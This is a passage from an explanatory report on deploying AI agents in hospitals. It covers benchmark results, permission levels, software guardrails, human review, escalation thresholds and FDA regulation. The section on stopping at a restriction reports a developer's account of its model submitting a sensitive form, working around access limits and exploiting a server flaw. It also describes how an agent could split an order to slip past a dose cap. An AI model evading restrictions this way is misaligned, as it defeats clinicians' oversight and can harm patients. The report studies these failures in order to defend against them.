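Stronger models have appeared since, so the best score today is probably higher. The scoring is also strict, because an agent has to pass every checkpoint in a task, and tasks have nearly seven on average. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion and more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning, so the 46% doesn't mean that the other 54% of patients would have come to harm. Some mistakes were serious, however. Claude Opus 4.6 said one patient was not taking a drug for stomach acid when the record listed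 pantoprazole, which is such a drug.

The three attempts also show that starting again is a poor way to recover from failure. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 46% chance on every task, it would have completed about 85% of tasks at least once and 10% all three times. The actual figures of 57% and 28% are much closer together, so the model must have succeeded fairly reliably on some tasks and failed repeatedly on others. Another attempt by the same model won't complete many of the tasks it repeatedly fails.

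Published descriptions disagree about whether MedAgentBench confirms that an order exists. *ClinEnv* (2026), which introduces another test of long tasks in health records, says MedAgentBench scores the database's state after the agent acts. Liu and colleagues say it judges the intended action without verifying that the record changed. Liu and colleagues are probably right, since two of them also worked on MedAgentBench. PhysicianBench checks for the orders themselves, so a hospital choosing a test for an agent that places orders should prefer that method.

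### MIRA and the emergency department

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an agent that handles a whole emergency visit. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested it on 574 past cases from a Boston hospital, covering eight diagnoses such as appendicitis and pneumonia (*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, 2026). The test took place in a sandbox, a copy of a record system that was not connected to real care. MIRA ran on GPT-4o and used another OpenAI model, o1-preview, for planning. It questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, prescribed drugs, requested procedures and admitted the patient with a diagnosis.

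MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of cases correctly. It did best on appendicitis (98.6%) and worst on pneumonia (72.4%). Two groups of German physicians then worked on 311 of the cases with the same simulated patients and kinds of tools.

| Group | Correct diagnosis in the 311 cases |
| --- | --- |
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Four board-certified physicians | 78.1% |
| Six physicians of mixed experience, four of them still in training | 71.1% |

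The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the test conditions may have favoured MIRA. In a real hospital, a doctor can order a whole panel of blood tests with one click. The sandbox had no panels, so physicians had to tick each test separately, whereas MIRA could easily list dozens. MIRA requested 51% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, compared with 28% for the board-certified group.

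The cases were also simpler than those an emergency department ordinarily sees. Every patient had one of the eight diagnoses, and the researchers had removed cases whose records lacked essential information. When MIRA requested a test that the real patient never had, the sandbox reported that no result was available, according to the supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. MIRA's orders couldn't change what happened to the patient, so the evaluation couldn't show whether it would notice and correct the effects of a bad order.

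In a separate experiment on whether to admit patients with pneumonia or a clot in the lung, MIRA sent home none of the 38 who needed admission. The true rate of missed admissions could still be as high as about 8%. MIRA also admitted 6 of the 20 clot patients who could have gone home. An unnecessary admission is a safer error than a missed one, though a full ward is worse for other patients.

When Ferber and colleagues changed the patient's sex, MIRA's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points over 80 cases, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 17.5. The drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, and they concluded that MIRA's accuracy was stable when patients' traits were altered. That conclusion seems too strong, because a drop of that size deserves a larger test.

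Newer models have improved slightly on MIRA's approach. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports that an updated version, MIRA-v2, reached 91.7% with Claude Sonnet 5 on 546 admissions covering 12 diseases. These cases differ from the original 574, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapted the design to run entirely on local computers, which would help a hospital keep patient data in-house. That study examined reasoning and confidence but left out the connection to a standard record system.

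An agent's diagnostic accuracy is a better reason to let it suggest diagnoses than to let it place orders. Ferber and colleagues expect agents to be used first for narrower tasks, such as listing a patient's home medicines, with a physician reviewing the result.

### A ladder of permissions

It is useful to arrange an agent's permissions as a ladder with four rungs.

| Permission | What the agent can do | When it is suitable | Example from the potassium task |
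| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Retrieve data without changing anything | The task needs the data | Potassium results, kidney function and current orders |
| Draft | Prepare a suggestion that a clinician edits and turns into an order | An error could be severe, or checking takes real thought | Potassium into a vein |
| Queue for approval | Complete an order that waits for a clinician's yes or no | An error could do harm, but a clinician can check the order quickly | A modest dose of potassium by mouth |
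| Execute | Place an order that takes effect immediately | Staff can undo it, an error would do little harm, and software can check it | The morning blood test |

How easily an action can be reversed depends on timing as well as on the action itself. Staff can cancel an order for tablets until the nurse gives them, so a hospital can make an action more reversible by delaying when it takes effect. A message to a patient can be hard to take back, because someone who reads "your results are normal" may cancel an appointment within minutes.

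Severity should reflect the worst plausible error, because nearly every routine order is usually harmless. Oral potassium is routine for most patients but dangerous for someone whose kidneys can't clear it. The agent's permission should therefore vary with the patient, for example dropping from "queue" to "draft" when kidney function is poor.

Ease of checking depends on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer can verify in a few seconds that 30 mEq follows from a potassium level of 3.2, but finding out why the potassium is low takes longer. Similarly, the drug and dose in an amlodipine renewal are easy to compare with the last prescription, but the comparison won't show that the woman has started simvastatin. If the three criteria point to different rungs, the hospital should use the lowest, because easy cancellation doesn't help if nobody notices the error.

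Hospitals should limit what an agent can read as well as what it can change. An agent that orders potassium replacement has no reason to open psychotherapy notes or the records of patients on another ward. Hospitals also have to consider permissions in combination. An agent that can both prescribe and edit the allergy list could remove the entry that would have blocked its prescription. An agent should never be able to change the data its own safety checks rely on.

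The main drawback of the more restrictive permission levels is that they take up clinicians' time, and treatment can be delayed if nobody reads the queue of orders awaiting approval. Who approves the orders, and how quickly, therefore has to be settled before the agent starts work.

### Putting the limits outside the model

A model may ignore a limit that appears only in its instructions, as many models ignored the guidelines in Peng and colleagues' tests. Limits are safer in ordinary software between the agent and the record, because that software applies the same rule whatever the model writes. Relying on the model alone is also risky because text from outsiders, such as a patient's message or a letter from another clinic, can carry instructions that an agent follows by mistake.

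For oral potassium, a hospital might let an order through only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The patient number matches the one in the original task.
- The potassium result is less than six hours old, and the patient has had no potassium since.
- A recent test shows adequate kidney function.
- The patient has no other active potassium order.
- The unit is mEq, and the total over 24 hours is at most 40.

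These numbers are illustrative, and clinicians would have to set the real ones. The last condition matters most for the sickest patients. At a potassium level of 2.5, the dosing rule gives 100 mEq, but a patient with a level that low needs a doctor's urgent attention as well as potassium. The software should block the order and page the doctor.

The hospital should list the drugs that the agent may prescribe, as Utah's pilots do, because a list of forbidden drugs would allow any drug its writers forgot. The list of permitted drugs should also specify doses and routes, since a drug that is fairly safe as a tablet may be dangerous as an injection.

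When MIRA filled in a request, the software let it choose only from valid options, such as 246 recognised laboratory tests. It therefore could not order a test that doesn't exist, but it could still pick a valid option that was wrong for the patient. A physician who reviewed 468 of its prescriptions, for 56 patients, found 11 wrong doses, 8 wrong units and 15 wrong routes. Those rates are low, but they would still produce many errors each day in a large hospital, which writes thousands of prescriptions daily.

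The same physician found no severe drug interactions and no doses unsuitable for a patient's kidneys. Three patients had duplicate or overlapping treatment, such as a repeated order for an anti-nausea drug. The physician considered each of these prescriptions clinically reasonable but thought the dosing instructions could have been clearer. Blocking every duplicate would therefore stop some reasonable prescriptions, so it would be better to send possible duplicates to a clinician. To prevent accidental repeats, the software can give each intended order a unique number and block any second order with the same number.

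Restricting an agent may reduce its accuracy less than developers fear. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* tested an agent called Decision2Care that could make only predefined types of decision. It diagnosed 86.5% of the 546 admissions correctly, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for MIRA-v2, depending on the model. Gallbladder inflammation accounted for more than half of its shortfall against the two versions of MIRA-v2 that did better. A loss of up to about five percentage points matters, but a hospital might reasonably accept it in return for an agent that is much easier to audit.

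The software also has to keep a log of every request, the data that came back, the rules it applied and the number of any order it created. It should record these directly, because the agent may report orders it never placed. Liu and colleagues' test software kept such a log, which helped them trace failures. For the potassium task, an auditor should be able to see which result the agent used, when the laboratory reported it, and whether anyone approved the order. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log.

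### Stopping at a restriction

Suppose the potassium level is 2.9. The dosing rule gives 60 mEq, but the software refuses the order because the limit is 40. If the limit applied only to single orders, the agent could place two orders for 30 mEq, and both would pass. The total would match the dosing rule, but the limit exists so that a doctor looks at the patient, and none would have. A limit on the 24-hour total closes this gap, but the hospital won't foresee every gap, so it also needs an agent that stops when the software refuses a request.

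Current models don't always stay within the limits set for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites. Across these cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around the limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

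These cases show that a capable model may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task, but they don't show how often a clinical agent would do so, because they came from a developer's own tests and internal use. In a hospital, a restriction may exist for a reason the agent can't see. A doctor may have locked a patient's record because a relative works on the ward, or a pharmacist may have suspended a drug after finding a faulty batch. An agent that got around either restriction could do harm even if its medical reasoning was sound.

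An agent that stopped at every error message would be of little use, however, because laboratory systems time out and requests sometimes have the wrong format. The software should distinguish a fault from a refusal. After a fault, the agent may correct the request or try again a set number of times. After a refusal, it should stop trying to reach the same result, report what it tried and which rule blocked it, and pass the case to a clinician.

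Sometimes a restriction will be wrong for the patient, and stopping will delay treatment. That is a good reason to send refused actions to a clinician quickly, but not to let the agent override the restriction. A clinician can examine the patient, find out why the rule exists and take responsibility for an exception.

If a test gives credit only for finished tasks, an agent that evades a limit may score better than one that stops. Evaluators should include tasks that the agent can't complete within its permissions, leave a workaround open in the sandbox, and count any use of it as a failure, even if the patient would have received the right dose. For the patient with a potassium level of 2.9, the agent passes if it doesn't order potassium, reports that the software blocked the dose, and pages the doctor.

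## Arranging human review and handover to a clinician

Paging a doctor about a blocked potassium order helps only if a doctor answers, notices what the agent missed and has time to correct it. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch an agent's errors therefore has to decide which cases they see, when they see them and what action they can take.

### Four ways to arrange review

Suppose a service receives 10,000 renewal requests a month, 100 of them unsafe to grant, and a clinician takes three minutes to review one.

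| Arrangement | Unsafe requests that a clinician sees | When | Clinician time per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read every decision first | 100 | Before the patient gets the drug | 500 hours |
| Review every decision afterwards | 100 | Hours or days later | 500 hours |
| Review a random 5% afterwards | About 5 | Days or weeks later | 25 hours |
| See only escalated cases | 90, if the trigger catches 90% | Before the patient gets the drug | 79 hours |

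A clinician who reads everything first can stop any error visible in the case, but all 10,000 patients have to wait. Live supervision takes even more physician time. In the Boston study of AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues had the supervising physician also talk to each patient afterwards to correct any errors. That was a sensible precaution for a first study, but it saves no physician time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser version at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner has to rate every reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over.

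Reviewing an action after it has been taken suits errors that do harm slowly. If the service renews amlodipine for the woman who also takes 40 mg of simvastatin, a clinician who notices the next day can still call her before much harm is likely. A review the next day would be too late if a patient had been given a wrong dose of potassium into a vein.

Reviewing a random sample of cases protects few individual patients. It mainly measures how often the agent makes mistakes, and it measures rare mistakes poorly. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a 5% sample will contain no dangerous renewals in about 60% of months. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) prefer that reviewers pick risky cases, such as those with unusual illnesses, unsupported citations or answers that change when the model runs again. A hospital should still include some random cases, because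 a list of known risks won't reveal an error that nobody expected.

A service can also change its arrangement as evidence builds up, as Utah's prescribing pilots do in three phases.

### Guardrailed AMIE

Google has tested a version of AMIE, called guardrailed AMIE, in which a physician reviews every decision before it reaches the patient but doesn't have to be present during the conversation. AMIE interviews the patient without giving an individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A second program checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites it up to three times. AMIE then drafts a standard clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician later reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

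Vedadi and colleagues tested this with actors in 60 text-chat scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give individual advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians graded the results.

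| Measure | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Listed danger signs covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (automated grader) | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, so a physician could handle roughly two thirds more patients. But the consultation times came from an earlier study, and doctors don't usually consult by text chat, so the saving over an ordinary visit could be quite different. The clinicians were also not used to the ban on giving advice and had no training in working under it. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, warn against treating the results as a measure of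 how well clinicians perform in practice.

The study provides stronger evidence for AMIE's interviewing than for physician review as a safety check. The reviewing physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. Independent graders thought the physicians had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases. Physicians did consistently correct invented details and often added advice to seek more urgent care, benefits these scores may not capture. They found editing mentally demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

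### Setting the threshold for escalation

Escalating only some cases saves a lot of time, but the clinician then depends on the trigger, the rule or model that picks those cases. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe requests that it escalates, and its specificity is the share of safe requests that it leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the number of cases sent to clinicians is

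$$0.90 \times 100 + 0.15 \times 9{,}900 = 90 + 1{,}485 = 1{,}575$$

Only 90 of the 1,575 requests a clinician sees are unsafe, or about one for every 16 safe requests. The other 10 unsafe requests go through without a clinician seeing them.

If the trigger produces a risk score, the hospital can raise or lower the threshold above which it escalates a case. The figures for the high and low thresholds here are also illustrative.

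| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases sent to clinicians | Unsafe cases among them | Unsafe cases let through | Clinician time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 70% | 97% | 367 | 70 | 30 | 18 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 85% | 1,575 | 90 | 10 | 79 hours |
| Low | 98% | 60% | 4,058 | 98 | 2 | 203 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle sends 20 more unsafe requests to a clinician and adds about three hours of review for each one. Lowering it from middle to low sends only eight more and adds over 15 hours for each. Three hours of review seems reasonable to prevent a serious injury, but 15 hours might do more good elsewhere in the clinic. The right threshold depends on the drug, so a hospital could reasonably set a lower one for blood thinners than for amlodipine.

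It also depends on staffing. If clinicians have only 50 hours a month for this work, they can review 1,000 of the 1,575 cases. Either the other patients will wait and perhaps run out of tablets, or the clinicians will speed up and miss more.

A hospital can't easily tell how many unsafe requests its trigger misses. Of the 8,425 requests that the trigger lets through, 10 are unsafe, and more than half of random samples of 500 would include none of them. It takes less work to run test cases with known dangers through the trigger and to ask pharmacists to report any unsafe renewals that reach them.

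### The argument that human review makes an agent safe

Amoei and colleagues point out that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains where to put it or how to tell whether it works. The usual argument is that an agent is safe because a clinician will catch its errors. It depends on four premises:

1. The reviewer sees what matters.
2. The reviewer has time to consider it.
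3. The reviewer's judgment is independent of the agent's.
4. The reviewer can overrule the agent, and this puts the patient's care right.

A doctor who read the summary of the man with chest pain would have seen "no other symptoms" and agreed that he had strained a muscle. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

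A reviewer who sees only the final result can also miss errors made along the way. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed hospital admissions in stages, giving AI systems only the information available at each stage. Physicians and other raters with clinical backgrounds then judged the decisions. In records from a Chinese cardiology department, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could cause moderate or severe harm. The figure was 35% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only proprietary model tested. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action. No patient received this care, and clinicians disagree about harm. When ten raters judged whether the same 50 errors could cause at least moderate harm, their agreement was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain,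 but a reviewer clearly needs to see the steps as well as the diagnosis.

Careful review works, but it takes time. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, or an hour and a half for 20 patients.

Hospitals often buy these systems to save clinicians time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients, and that the time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations that concluded drafts could even add work. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, warned in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes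 Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". Adapting the drafts to each physician's style reduced editing by 26%.

A second reader adds less protection if both readers fail on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues give an example of 1,000 cases in which clinicians get 9.5% wrong and a model gets 7.5% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, perhaps because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues recommend that each hospital measure this overlap on its own cases before adopting a model.

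Reviewers are more likely to repeat an agent's errors once they have seen its answer, as the trial of planted errors in Pakistan showed. This has also happened in real care at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, where an early version of its AI tool advised clinicians. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from these clinics. The tool had made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and clinicians had fully or partly adopted them in 67 of those. The clinicians had met the patients and were free to ignore the tool. Follow-up found that no patients had come to harm.

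Reviewers don't always defer, however. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI system that reads lung tissue samples. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but pathologists harmfully adopted its errors in only 12. They may have resisted better because they could check the AI's answer against the sample. A doctor who reviews an agent's summary of an interview has no such direct evidence.

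**Overruling the agent.** A veto is enough to stop a single unsafe renewal, but an agent that manages a patient over several days keeps making decisions after the veto. Chen and colleagues tested how well systems correct themselves when overruled, using 150 cases in which a system had made its first significant error. Telling the system only that its decision was rejected and that it should reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors, while explaining the problem, the right action and the reason fixed 73.6%.

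Even so, a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within the next two stages in 30.2% of cases where the rejection came with an explanation, compared with 19.7% where it did not. Some systems seem to have kept following the correction after new results had made it out of date. A reviewer who overrules an agent should therefore explain why and check its next few decisions.

### Testing reviewers and paying for their time

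Defenders of human review can reply that these faults come from organising review badly. A hospital can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in their queue, and it can pay for the time that careful review takes.

Planted errors can reveal how well clinicians review AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of them did not adequately address the errors. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

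If clinicians did as badly in the escalation example and caught only 30% of the 90 unsafe cases escalated to them, they would miss 63. With the 10 that the trigger missed, 73 of the 100 unsafe requests would go through. If clinicians caught 80%, 28 would go through. They would probably do better with escalated cases than with routine drafts, because the escalation itself is a warning, but a hospital should measure whether they do.

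About 60 planted cases would be enough to estimate an 80% catch rate to within 10 percentage points. They should include missing information as well as wrong doses, and the software must prevent any planted order from reaching a patient. Reviewers' pay should cover the time a proper review takes, with no bonus for speed. Amoei and colleagues also recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's. For a renewal, this could mean checking the medicine list before seeing the agent's decision.

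Reviewers also have to stay skilled at the work they check. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that pathologists need to maintain their own expertise as AI takes on more of the caseload, because they can't oversee work they no longer know how to do. Reviewers should therefore spend part of each week working on cases without AI.

This reply has some merit because it replaces the claim that a clinician makes the agent safe with a measured rate at which reviewers catch planted errors, and the hospital can decide whether that rate is good enough. But planted cases contain only errors that somebody thought of, and paying for proper review removes some of the savings that made the agent attractive. If reviewers keep missing planted errors, the hospital should reduce what the agent may do on its own.

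### Using a second model as the checker

A second model can read every case in seconds and doesn't get tired. Wu and colleagues tested several arrangements on their specialist consultation cases, including a model reviewing its own answer, a second model revising the first model's answer, and a model combining several independent answers. Teams of models did better than the best single model only when a strong model did the final review. Teams that mixed models from different companies also did better than models reviewing their own work, probably because the mixed models shared fewer errors.

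Using different systems doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Amoei and colleagues cite a classic experiment that ran 27 separately written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Models are also unreliable judges of harm. In Chen and colleagues' audit, the judge model rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, while clinicians rated 23.5% potentially unsafe, and its agreement with them was poor (0.21, where 1 is perfect). A checker like this would give clinicians many false alarms and could still miss cases they consider unsafe. Checkers work better on narrow questions. The one in guardrailed AMIE looked only for individual advice, and graders still found possible advice in 10% of interviews, but no definite advice.

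Adding agents can make a system less careful. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

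With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five or less for two more. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Each agent tended to stick to its own part, as people sometimes do when they assume that someone else is responsible.

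When Claude agents built software together, having them review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program, helped more. Combining a safety lead with written safety requirements for the whole system worked most reliably. These results may not carry over to agents that treat patients, but a hospital that adds a checking model should still give it responsibility for the whole outcome, the data to judge it and the power to stop an action. The hospital should also name a clinician responsible for the whole system, because a doctor, a pharmacist and a checking model could each rely on the others to check.

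### Handing over the case

When the renewal agent finds the simvastatin prescription, it should hold the renewal and send the case to a clinician with a short explanation. The clinician needs to know the patient's simvastatin dose and the limit it exceeds, how many amlodipine tablets she has left, and what the agent has told her. The message should also list what the agent didn't ask or couldn't confirm, such as whether she has muscle pain.

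The clinician should be able to open the original record and conversation from this message. Hider, Wright and Needle (2026) note in *Clinical Reach into the Cognitive Space (CRITiCS)* that in mental health care the warning of a serious event may be a single sentence in a long record. A summary could easily leave that sentence out.

The clinician also needs suitable ways to respond. The physicians who reviewed guardrailed AMIE could only send a message or request a follow-up, and in interviews they asked for options such as calling the patient, ordering tests or sending an ambulance. For the renewal, the clinician might approve a few days' supply of amlodipine so that the woman doesn't run out while her doctor decides what to do about the simvastatin.

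The agent's trigger shouldn't be the only route to a clinician. The woman should be able to ask for a person at any point, and her pharmacist should be able to send the case back if they notice the two drugs together. Each case also needs a deadline and a second person to contact if the first doesn't respond. Someone with chest pain can't wait in the same queue as a routine renewal, so the system should tell them to call an ambulance immediately, before a clinician reads the case.

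## Meeting the law and settling who is responsible

The laws that apply to a system also depend partly on whether a clinician reviews its output before anyone acts on it. US device law exempts some software on the assumption that a health professional will check its reasoning. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or acts by itself. Software that takes over a professional's work may also break state licensing laws.

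### When decision support counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, but in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that software must meet to be excluded. The table applies them to a model that answers a pharmacist's question about whether amlodipine interacts with simvastatin, and to an agent that renews the amlodipine prescription.

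| Criterion | Interaction answer read by a pharmacist | Agent that renews the prescription |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing | Met | Met, unless it reads data from a continuous sensor |
| Works from medical information, such as drug labels and patient records | Met | Met |
| Supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it | Met if it offers options | Not met, because the software makes the decision |
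| Lets the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation | Met if it shows the label and the patient's doses | Not met, because nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect |

The pharmacist's case is fairly easy because FDA counts pharmacists as health professionals and lists drug-interaction notices among its examples of exempt software. A specific directive would normally fail the third criterion, though FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. Here the pharmacist could suggest a lower dose of simvastatin or a different cholesterol drug, so the answer should mention both.

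The fourth criterion is harder for a language model to meet. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they relied on, and which facts about the patient are missing. A link to the current drug label covers part of this. But a company that builds on another developer's model may not know what data the model was trained on.

A professional also needs enough time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA considers time-critical software a device because people rely more on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider can therefore be exempt from device rules, but similar software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't.

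Software that makes recommendations to patients can't qualify for the exclusion, which covers only advice to health professionals. If a company marketed the same interaction checker to patients like the woman on amlodipine, it would be a device. This makes sense, since she is much less able than a pharmacist to judge whether the answer is sound. However, FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk patient software.

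General-purpose chatbots mostly escape medical device regulation, because whether a product counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it to do. OpenAI, for example, said at launch that its health service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots. It quotes Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, who considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. A company that tests a medical chatbot and openly sells it for medical use can therefore face stricter rules than a company whose general chatbot answers the same questions for millions of people.

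### FDA and agents that prescribe

FDA has cleared at least one system that carries out part of a treatment. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* describes UpDoc, which manages medicines for type 2 diabetes. Patients report their data by voice or chat and receive new instructions under a plan their clinician specified. FDA cleared it in December 2025 through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

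UpDoc calls this the first clearance of a device with a patient-facing language model. But a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The company and the department may be using different definitions, since UpDoc's summary describes the conversational part as a way to collect data. The clearance is a precedent for devices that carry out a clinician's plan, but a weak one for an agent that decides by itself whether a patient should stay on a drug.

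That second kind of agent is already in use in Utah, where Doctronic's system renews prescriptions under a state waiver of licensing rules. Members of the state's medical licensing board have opposed the waiver. A commentary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the system is a medical device under FDA guidance. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

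Both sides could be partly right. A state can decide who may practise medicine there, but it can't waive federal rules on the products practitioners use. Federal drug law also requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", and a bill in Congress would amend that law to let AI prescribe. FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). FDA could reverse that enforcement decision, and a hospital in another state shouldn't treat it as permission.

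### What FDA may require next

In August 2026 FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It suggests judging risk on two scales. One is how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. The other is what the software does, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four levels:

- giving information without directing anyone
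- directing someone to act
- acting under a professional's supervision
- acting fully autonomously

The second level can apply to both closed-ended and agentic roles. Telling a patient to go to the emergency room is a closed-ended answer, but it scores higher than a risk estimate because the patient will probably follow it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA is considering whether patient-facing software carries more risk. The agency also recognises that a chatbot may become more directive as a conversation goes on.

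The FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. A system would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. For an agent, these would include planning and carrying out several steps. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the system alongside real care without letting it affect patients.

The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The argument for it is that nobody can test every possible conversation in advance. But Lenz, a regulatory consultant, notes that the FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice, although earlier guidance allowed it. Monitoring, like other reviews after the fact, would also do little about rare, severe errors.

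None of this is policy yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions are devices or how the two scales relate to FDA's existing device classes, and that formal rules could be years away. FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but wants FDA to refine them and to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. The AMA has also called for risk-based oversight.

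### Therapy chatbots before FDA's advisers

The FDA's outside advisers on digital health met on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI for mental health. The FDA asked them to imagine a chatbot that doctors prescribe to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. It then asked about a version sold without a prescription, one that also diagnoses depression, and one that treats several conditions.

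According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing the chatbot, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause symptoms similar to those of depression. It also wanted the patient and clinician to agree beforehand on what to do if symptoms got worse. The committee was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. It suggested that a fully autonomous version might have to perform as well in trials as one with human involvement. It also doubted that a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used, was a suitable comparison group.

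The committee's advice doesn't bind FDA. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by the time of the meeting, none of which used generative AI for mental health. According to FDA Law Blog's *CDRH's FY 2027 Proposed Guidances* (2026), FDA plans to issue draft guidance on the evidence needed for such chatbots in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

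Patients can already use some of these products legally. A pilot called TEMPO exempts companies from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot may produce much better evidence than the FDA has now, but Limbic's patients are using a therapy agent before the FDA has decided whether it is safe and effective.

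### State laws on licences and therapy

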